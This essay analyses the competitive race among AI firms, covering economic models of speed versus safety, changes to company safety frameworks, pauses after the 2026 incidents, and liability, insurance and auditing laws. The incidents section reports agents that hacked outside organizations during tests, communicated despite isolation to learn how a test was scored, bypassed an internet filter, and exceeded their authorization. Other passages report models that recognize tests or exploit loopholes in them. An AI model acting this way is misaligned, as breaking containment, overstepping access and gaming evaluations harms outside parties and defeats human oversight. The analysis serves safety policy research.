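Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modeled firms that divide resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, while investing in safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

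They also found a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. A calculation much simpler than their model shows how this can happen. Let q be the chance of doom, V the value of winning, D each firm's loss from doom and N the number of equally matched firms. If AGI arrives, each firm in the race expects

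(1 − q)·V/N − q·D

A firm that stays out while the others continue has an expected value of −q·D, because doom would harm it anyway. Racing is therefore better than staying out, however many rivals there are. But the expected value of racing falls below zero once N exceeds (1 − q)·V/(q·D).

Suppose q is 20% and both V and D are $1 trillion. The critical number of firms is then four. With three firms, each expects to gain $67 billion by racing. With five, each expects to lose $40 billion by racing and $200 billion by staying out. The $200 billion figure assumes that one firm's withdrawal wouldn't make the remaining race any safer. In an article by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), Dziuda explained that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

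The critical size also determines how extra money affects safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, they can also make it safer because each firm can pursue both speed and safety, whereas in a crowded market they make it more dangerous. Risk could therefore rise even as a firm's safety budget grows, if its speed budget grows as well.

Under this model, executives who warn about AI but build it anyway may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down, because it would relieve the pressure to keep up. But a firm that wanted to seem responsible or burden smaller rivals could make the same public statements, so we can't infer much from the statements alone.

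### Whether more rivals make the race worse

A year earlier, Polborn (2025) had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. Polborn's paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, begins with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly would not have gone ahead if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

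In Polborn's own model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, a number x. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but somewhere there is an unknown level that triggers a catastrophe for everyone. Player i's expected payoff is

U_i = [1 − F(x_max)]·π_i·x_i^α / Σ_j x_j^α − F(x_max)

Here x_max is the loosest level any player chooses, and F(x_max) is the chance that it triggers the catastrophe. The fraction is the player's chance of winning, and a higher α means a small technical advantage has a larger effect on that chance. π_i is the value of winning, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1.

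A player that is more careful than its least careful rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In any stable outcome where nobody randomizes, all players therefore choose the same level of caution. That level depends only on the player that values winning most. If a small advantage raises the chance of winning enough, everyone drops all restrictions, even if winning is worth little compared with survival.

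The players loosen their restrictions until loosening them another 1% would reduce the chance of survival by

α·π·(N − 1) / [N·(N + π)]

percent, where π belongs to the player that values winning most. With α = 1 and π = 0.5, that is 0.10% for two players, 0.07% for five and 0.04% for ten. Two is the most dangerous number in this example, because with more rivals a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins. By the same formula, however, two stops being the worst case if winning is worth more than avoiding catastrophe.

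In this model, the only drawback of restrictions is reduced power, whereas in the 2026 model firms fund safety and speed from the same budget. Which model is more realistic depends on the precaution. Denying an agent internet access mainly makes it less useful, but research on how the agent works uses computing resources that could train its successor. We therefore can't say from theory alone whether a merger between two AI firms would make a catastrophe less likely.

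### Racing against the firms' own interests

A faster race also leaves less time for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled the danger at a given moment as

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S)

F is how capable the system is, Ḟ is how fast it is improving, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. The first term covers the danger of having such a system, and the second covers the danger of training a stronger one whose behavior nobody yet knows. In the calibrated version, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

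The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three firms race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three instead followed one rule, chosen in their joint interest, for the share of computing power devoted to making AI more capable, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. The rule is based only on the firms' own losses, and the losses to the rest of society would be a reason to go slower still.

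Two forces cause the difference in risk. Each firm counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, and each wants to win the commercial prize. Gan estimates that competition for the prize explains about 65% of the difference, or 44% in a version with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If firms published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead and they would slow to the coordinated pace. However, real open-source releases come with delays and leave some work unpublished.

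On these assumptions, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every firm's computing power would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6% if the race continued. This is a reason not to judge firms only by how much they spend on safety.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the model's firms would race at the assumed speed. The percentages illustrate how much harm racing could do if the scenario is roughly right. They are not forecasts, nor are they evidence that real firms are racing for the reasons in the model.

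### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both cooperated. People often describe the AI race this way to explain why nobody stops. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes that description. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

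The objection is that a firm gains nothing from winning if it doesn't survive. Suppose two firms will each earn $50 billion if both stop developing more powerful systems or if both continue. If only one continues, it will earn $100 billion and the other will earn $10 billion. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing, and it can happen only if at least one firm continues. The table gives one firm's expected earnings.

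| What happens | 10% chance of catastrophe | 60% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| It continues, rival stops | $90 billion | $40 billion |
| It stops, rival continues | $9 billion | $4 billion |
| Both continue | $45 billion | $20 billion |

At 10%, each firm does better by continuing whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 60%, each firm does better by doing what its rival does, so the firms can settle into either both stopping or both continuing. Both are better off if they both stop, but each has to believe that the other will.

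In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found the same change in a more general model. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further development, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. They quote a public exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and said he thought so. Dario Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement."

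Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm can immediately see the other stop, development ends at a definite point, because the first to stop knows the other will follow. If firms learn that a rival has stopped slowly enough, both may continue until disaster strikes. Two firms that each strongly suspect the other will never stop will also continue until disaster strikes, even if both are willing to stop. Better monitoring can backfire at moderate levels of trust, because a firm that will quickly learn when its rival stops is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

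Research on how to check whether a company has stopped training a powerful model could therefore be very valuable to society. But a firm that funded it would gain little unless its rivals accepted the method, and then they would benefit just as much.

This version of the objection gives more hope for an agreement, but it doesn't show that firms will reach one without help. It also depends on executives believing the risk is high. A chief executive who thinks the chance of disaster is 1% belongs in the first column of the table, or to the left of it.

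More safety research might not be enough to end the race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose systems become dangerous when their capabilities get ahead of safety, which improves at a steady rate. Evenly matched firms pause if their capabilities are only slightly beyond what is safe, but race if they are far beyond it, presumably because the pause needed would be too long to be worth it. The race can continue even when safety improves almost as fast as firms can develop AI.

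### Releasing too soon or waiting for someone else

Competition can also affect when a firm releases a system it has already built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release now or test privately and decide later. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, while private tests may be wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing early costs each of two firms an average of $20 million in damages and lost sales. There is an 80% chance that both firms' systems are safe, in which case they will share a later market worth $1 billion. A firm that releases first gets 70% of that market instead of half, for an average gain of $160 million. Both firms therefore release early. Neither gets the larger share, and each loses an average of $20 million that it would have saved if both had waited.

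Firms are more tempted to release early when their systems are similar. A lead is valuable mainly when the rival's system is also safe, since an unsafe rival would have to leave the market anyway. Fear of missing out can add to the pressure. Sometimes both firms would be content to wait, but each releases early because it expects the other to.

Similarity can also have the opposite effect. If two systems work in nearly the same way, both firms learn from the first release whether their own system is safe. Each may then prefer to let the other take the risk of releasing first, particularly if its own tests are poor. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe system rises, firms go from releasing too early, to releasing less than would maximize their joint profit, to not releasing early at all, which is what they would have agreed on together.

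This resembles the free-riding on research that Arrow described, except that the experiment takes place in public and its failure may harm strangers. Choi and colleagues find that when the potential harm to society is large, it is usually best if neither firm releases early. They also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent any further damage. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that has copied itself elsewhere or for weights that anyone can download.

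Their benchmark for a single firm helps answer the earlier objection that AI companies don't capture all the benefits of AI. The firm's incentives match society's when its share of the harm equals the share of the benefits it keeps as profit, with the rest going to customers. A firm that keeps a quarter of a system's benefits should therefore bear a quarter of the harm rather than all of it. Even with liability set correctly, though, competition from a rival could push the firm to release too soon.

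### Promises to pause that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks offer a partial test of these models because they record when a firm would slow down. In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its AI models. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, the company wrote that it might lower its requirements if a rival were about to pass a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger.

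On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. It would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, and would rely more on published safety plans and risk reports, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This condition resembles Armstrong's result, in which the leading team can be as careful as its head start allows. It also means that the promise to pause no longer applies when the race is closest, which is when the models predict the most pressure to neglect safety.

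OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to remain more protective than the other company.

The reasoning behind such clauses works better for misuse than for loss of control. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, refusing the same request achieves little. But a system that escapes human control is a new danger whatever rivals have released. Suppose two firms' systems each have an independent 5% chance of escaping. Adding the second system nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, from 5% to 9.75%.

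Anthropic can reasonably argue that a promise to stop while others continued would have given the lead to less careful companies. However, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a firm can make its rivals slow down by credibly committing to caution. Gan's results are less encouraging, since rivals slow down only partially and one firm's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all firms. In any case, a promise isn't very credible if the company can rewrite it whenever it hurts its business.

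Anthropic changed the policy in the same month that it risked a large contract by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Its values apparently affected which customers it would serve more than how fast it would develop AI, possibly because it could limit Claude's military use and still keep up with OpenAI, whereas a pause would have put it behind.

### The 2026 incidents and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, firms had to decide whether to slow down after a real failure. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that someone had attacked its systems, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated with each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly looking for information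 on how the test was scored.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests since April because the tests were set up incorrectly. It later stopped its outside hacking tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some staff moved to security work. On September 3, OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

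Less than three weeks later, an agent got past a filter meant to limit its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

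These decisions probably put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because its rivals didn't wait. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. A firm that cared only about being first would be unlikely to have shelved a finished model in the same month. The simplest race models therefore overstate the pressure to be first, at least for a firm that has just had a public failure and faces lawsuits and investigations over it.

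### What incidents do to the incentive

The pauses may show that incentives work once harm becomes visible or, less favorably, that firms take costly precautions only after someone has been hurt. The earlier model of safety spending is compatible with both readings. A firm with $1 trillion to lose that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% has an expected loss of $1 billion, and in the model that is exactly the threshold below which research isn't worth starting. If an incident convinces the firm that the chance is 1%, it will spend $2.3 billion. Its response is sensible given its beliefs, but it spends nothing on research before the incident.

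Incidents can also raise the private return on safety research more directly. Business customers may hesitate to let agents into their systems, insurers may charge more, and a government may investigate. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay skeptical of Anthropic's hope that competition will make firms safer, accepts that this kind of pressure can work. Untrustworthy models upset customers, so a company tries to fix them quickly, and once it finds a fix, its rivals need one too.

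However, there is little sign that customers punished OpenAI. Its annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion in late September, up from a reported $40 billion or more in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Axios relied on unnamed sources, and some contracts may predate the attack. But if the figures are roughly right, courts and governments gave OpenAI more reason to be careful than its customers did.

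OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, and by September 20 another agent had got past its restrictions. This second incident suggests that the response to the first was incomplete. It doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, since no set of precautions will stop every failure. Even so, the competing releases would have made it harder for OpenAI to wait.

Learning from incidents works best for failures that happen often and do limited damage. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks will produce plenty of complaints to learn from, but a system with a 1% chance of permanently escaping human control may produce none before it escapes. Some of the necessary research also takes years, so a firm that waits for a warning may not have time to finish it.

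Even a clear warning might not slow firms down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as quickly as possible despite an expected loss, because the winner takes nearly everything. In that model, smaller disasters don't slow the race because they don't shrink the prize. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence against this prediction, but they lasted only weeks. Testing it would require a pause long enough to make a firm lose its place in the race.

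By September some executives were asking for a way to slow down together. Amodei called for companies to coordinate their pace and for outside evaluators to work inside them, and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns. Amodei's and Altman's statements are what we would expect from firms in Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case, while Zuckerberg's answer suggests that he either thinks the risk is lower or has more confidence in each company's own judgment. The White House accord that Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies signed that month sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race.

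### Failures that existing methods could have prevented

The 2026 Singapore Consensus concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It added that developing better methods is not enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make companies use them. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of leading AI firms. It was published in July and draws on a meeting in May, before the Hugging Face attack.

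Anthropic's break-ins fit that description, since the company attributed them to tests it had set up incorrectly. Keeping a hacking test away from other people's computers is a matter of safety practice and requires no scientific breakthrough. Funding more research would not have helped much if nobody checked the setup. Underinvestment in research therefore explains only part of what went wrong in 2026. But the same race can lead companies both to underinvest in research and to check their tests poorly, because checking also takes time.

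Other failures do need research. The consensus also warned that some models can now tell when someone is testing them. In 2026, Apollo Research found that one of Anthropic's Claude models recognized tests so often that Apollo said its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of how the model would really behave. Careful practice can't make a test informative if the model acts differently whenever it recognizes one. A firm would also have trouble selling a solution to customers who have never noticed the problem.

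Independent grades reflect both research and practice. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best overall grade, a C+, but no company got above a D for existential safety. The summer 2026 index, which Anthropic led, came before most of the pauses. Such grades wouldn't necessarily have revealed a badly configured test.

The failing grades of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral may matter more than the average grade. If Polborn is right that the least careful player determines the danger for everyone, Anthropic's better grade offers limited protection. But a less capable system may also be less dangerous, so a failing grade is most worrying when the company is close to the lead.

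## Laws, liability and audits that change a firm's incentives

A firm that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever a rival gets too far ahead. Governments can give it more lasting reasons for caution by making it liable for harm it causes, requiring it to insure against that harm, requiring it to disclose how it manages risk, or setting how much it must spend on safety. So far they have mostly required disclosure, and only recently. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary at the start of 2026, although 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

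### Damages for accidents that could have been worse

Liability addresses the externality directly by making a firm pay for harm to strangers, which gives it a reason to study how to prevent that harm. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, so raising damages beyond that amount wouldn't make it more careful. After the worst disasters, there might also be no working courts to hear claims.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, suggested a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages, so that the firm paid for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that condition.

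A fault in an AI system might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage and a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion, most of which nobody could collect. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages for the small accident, the firm expects to pay an extra $1 billion, which matches the expected loss from the catastrophe. The firm then has good reason to fix the fault before release, and to pay for research if nobody knows how to fix it. Weil would set higher punitive damages when the precautions against the small accident would also have made the large one less likely.

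The plan works only if a small accident happens first, and a system that behaves well until it can escape supervision may never cause one. The accident must also cause someone a loss, because nobody has a claim if engineers stop an escape in time. The court also has to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance. If the true chance is ten times lower, the right award is $1 billion rather than $10 billion, and no expert witness could say with confidence which figure is correct.

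American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be acceptable, and the award in the example is 200 times those damages. Such an award would also bankrupt a start-up, so Weil wants firms to carry insurance as well.

Existing law is far from this. American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. But the directive compensates people for injury and for damaged property or data, so someone whom a chatbot misled before an election would rarely have a claim.

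### When insurers make firms more careful

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. It can also make the company more careful, if the insurer inspects it, charges more for unsafe practices or refuses to cover it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines which effect is stronger. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells such insurance, though the company did not fund the paper.

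Insurers have a mixed record in reducing harm. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the American government did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made companies pollute more, but insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced accidents. Cyber insurers have sometimes found it cheaper to help clients avoid lawsuits than to prevent break-ins.

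Trout explains the pattern partly by the size and number of policies. Inspecting a thousand small clients costs more than inspecting one large one, and an insurer watches closely any policy big enough to ruin it. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on certain compulsory cover for nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants and help set the premiums. Insurers that face competition have less reason to do this, because a rival can offer a client a lower price once it has become safer.

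From this Trout derives a mandate that would probably achieve little for AI and one that might work.

| | Mandate likely to fail | Mandate Trout favors |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| What it covers | A wide range of harms, many small and frequent | Specific catastrophes |
| Amount | About $100 million, with many exclusions | $2 billion or more, including weapons and failures of critical infrastructure |
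| Who may sell it | Almost anyone, including the firm's own insurance subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers, and no subsidiary that insures just its parent |

Insurers wouldn't offer the second kind unprompted. Trout's conversations with them suggest that a few might sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the limit, but that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. Trout would therefore encourage AI firms to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint insurer if the AI firms didn't. Even at a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 pace.

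A mutual insurer would address the free-riding that Arrow described. Its members would pay each other's claims, so each would gain when any of them learned how to prevent an accident. That would give them a reason to fund research together and share the results, which few other remedies do.

A $2 billion policy is too small to add much to the fear of loss at a firm with $1 trillion at stake, 500 times what the insurer would have. The benefit would have to come from the inspections and the joint research. Trout argues for capping liability at a high level on the grounds that firms and insurers probably stop adding precautions once the potential loss is large enough. If so, a larger policy wouldn't help much either.

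Insurers also need some idea of the risk. They have priced nuclear accidents reasonably well, but the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the long closures of businesses during COVID-19 took them by surprise. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout cites, doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout replies that even a crude premium based on how widely a company uses its models would discourage it from deploying them too fast. That may be true, but the premium would not fall if the company made one of its models safer.

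If a company owes damages only when it falls below the industry's usual standard, a monopoly insurer can limit claims by keeping that standard low, so it has less interest in research that would raise the standard. Strict liability removes this incentive because the company owes damages whether or not it met the standard.

None of this helps voters or people under surveillance, and Trout accepts that insurance works poorly for harms that are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace. No law discussed below requires firms to buy catastrophe insurance.

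### What firms must disclose

Disclosure laws target a firm's incentive to avoid looking for a danger or to keep quiet about it. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's RAISE Act.

| Law | When it applies | Main safety duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | From August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | Test the most powerful models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
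| SB 53 | From January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

The EU's safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has it. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also protects employees who report serious risks (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). New York's lawmakers amended their act to resemble California's.

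None of these laws requires a firm to do safety research as defined earlier. They require it to test models, reduce risks, write plans and report failures, all of which it can do with existing methods. EU law comes closest, because it requires tests that reflect the state of the art. A firm therefore has to adopt better tests once someone invents them, but it doesn't have to invent any. It might even prefer that nobody invent them, since a better test would raise the legal standard for every firm.

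The laws could still encourage research indirectly. A weak test would embarrass a firm that must publish its results, and a firm that must reduce a risk may have to develop a new method if no existing one works.

Whether these laws change a firm's incentives on political harm depends on which risks they cover. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so it doesn't cover a slow loss of trust in elections. The EU AI Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025, a few months after dropping persuasion from its own framework, while Meta refused to sign.

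The fines also differ greatly. Anthropic took in $1 million roughly every 12 minutes during the first nine months of 2026, so a single fine under SB 53 would hardly affect its budget. At that rate, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.3 billion. In California, publicity may matter more than the fine, especially if a violation becomes evidence in a lawsuit.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which makes part of each framework legally binding. This makes a firm's promises more credible but also riskier to make. A firm can still revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its pause commitment. It cited competition, and the timing may be a coincidence, but lawyers would probably now advise firms to promise less.

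### Private regulators and California's auditors

Disclosure relies on the firm's own account. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious system. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the license of any whose clients fell short of those outcomes.

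Allowing private regulators to compete for AI companies as clients, under government oversight, would help with a shortage of expertise, since a government agency struggles to hire people who understand new models and its rules go out of date quickly. It could also create demand for safety research, because a regulator with a better test could win clients. But the government must be able to measure the outcome. It can count how often medical chatbots give dangerous advice, but until the first catastrophe happens, a lax regulator would have the same record of preventing catastrophes as a strict one.

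California lawmakers started with a similar proposal but weakened it considerably, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Under the first AI version of the bill, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify models. Each body needed a plan for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons, "malign persuasion" and models that act on their own. A developer with a certified model would have had a complete defense against some lawsuits for injury or property damage. A later draft replaced that defense with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove.

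The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, has no such shield and doesn't specify particular risks. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for recognizing expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organizations. No company has to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the phrase's exact meaning is unclear, but a court might count an audit in the company's favor.

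The definition of an audit also became narrower. In an earlier draft, the auditor checked whether a system met state law's minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security. In the final version, the auditor assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that the company needs in order to comply. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its testing procedure without asking whether the procedure would find a dangerous model.

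Under a companion law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may conduct such audits from January 1, 2029. They must list any faults they find, suggest remedies where appropriate, state whether the company followed its internal safety rules, and say what they couldn't examine. They must keep the evidence for ten years. The report goes to the company, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

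Newsom brought some deadlines forward in an executive order on September 18. The criteria for expert auditors are now due by May 1, 2027, while Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1 of that year as the deadline for the registry. Newsom also asked for recommendations by November 16, 2026, on whether outside auditors should verify firms' safety frameworks and whether the most advanced models need a government-checked shutdown switch.

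A day after signing the two auditing bills, Newsom signed a California law that requires operators of companion chatbots to commission independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Audits for catastrophic risks remain voluntary. Legislators, like firms, seem to respond to visible harm. Parents of children who use chatbots complain to legislators and sue, but catastrophic risks don't yet have victims whose families could do the same.

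### When the firm pays its auditor

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the sponsor of AB 1405, argued that industry shouldn't "grade its own homework", CBS News reports. But the company will still choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 allows payment at ordinary market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An auditor who reports an unfavorable result will therefore still be paid for that audit, but the company may not hire them again the next year.

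AB 1405 addresses some of the more obvious conflicts of interest. Auditors can't assess their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit, and no one may audit work that they had major responsibility for at the company within the past 12 months. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The legislature removed that ban, so auditors can still hope to be hired by the company once the audit ends.

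Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories polluted less.

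California could copy the random assignment and the common fund, but rechecking an audit of an AI model would be harder than taking a second reading at a chimney. Two competent teams can test the same model for hidden aims and reach different conclusions, with no agreed way to settle the disagreement.

### Cost, incumbents and unreliable tests

Industry groups opposed California's auditing laws largely because good standards don't exist yet. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards would produce audits of uneven quality. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to California having its own rules while national and international standards were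 still developing.

The objection about standards is strong, since some models now recognize tests and, as Bengio and colleagues add, exploit loopholes in them. An audit that relies on such tests might give the public false confidence and give the firm a document it can use in court. However, auditors need better tests, and companies have less reason to pay for them if nobody is going to use them. Good standards could therefore take a long time to develop if audits aren't required first.

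The costs may weigh more on small firms. If reports, lawyers and outside tests cost $5 million a year, a firm with $44 billion in revenue would spend about 0.01% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $20 million would spend a quarter. A large firm might therefore welcome regulation that keeps small rivals out. OpenAI supported both of the auditing laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua. OpenAI could equally have sincerely wanted rules that bind everyone.

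SB 53 largely avoids this problem by placing its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, for which the same $5 million would be at most 1% of revenue. But a revenue threshold can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024, saying it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether people were using the model in high-risk settings.

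### Evaluators inside firms and the White House accord

Even a strict audit before release would have come too late to stop the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test, or the September incident at OpenAI, which happened during training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match it. In an executive order, Newsom asked experts to consider something similar for California.

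An evaluator working on site at an AI company might notice a badly configured test before anyone ran it. If the evaluator works for an independent organization, they also have no company stock or promotion at stake. This could weaken the pressures on staff described earlier and make it harder for executives to avoid learning about a danger.

It is less clear what evaluators could do about their findings. If they can't publish them or stop a training run, they depend on the same executives as everyone else to act. The firm could also withdraw their access. American bank examiners have far stronger legal powers and have long worked inside large banks, yet a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they watched.

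The White House accord, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and Mondaq describes the companies as endorsing a federal vision that favors self-regulation over government oversight.

The accord may have some indirect legal effect, since a company that advertises its promises and then ignores them could be sued for deceiving the public. Several states already accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. But a company can satisfy the accord's promises with an auditor it picks itself, and the reported terms don't require it to study new dangers.

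### A minimum share for safety

Governments could set the amount of safety research directly rather than relying on private returns. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. OpenAI voluntarily made a similar commitment when it promised 20% of its computing power to safety research, but it broke that promise.

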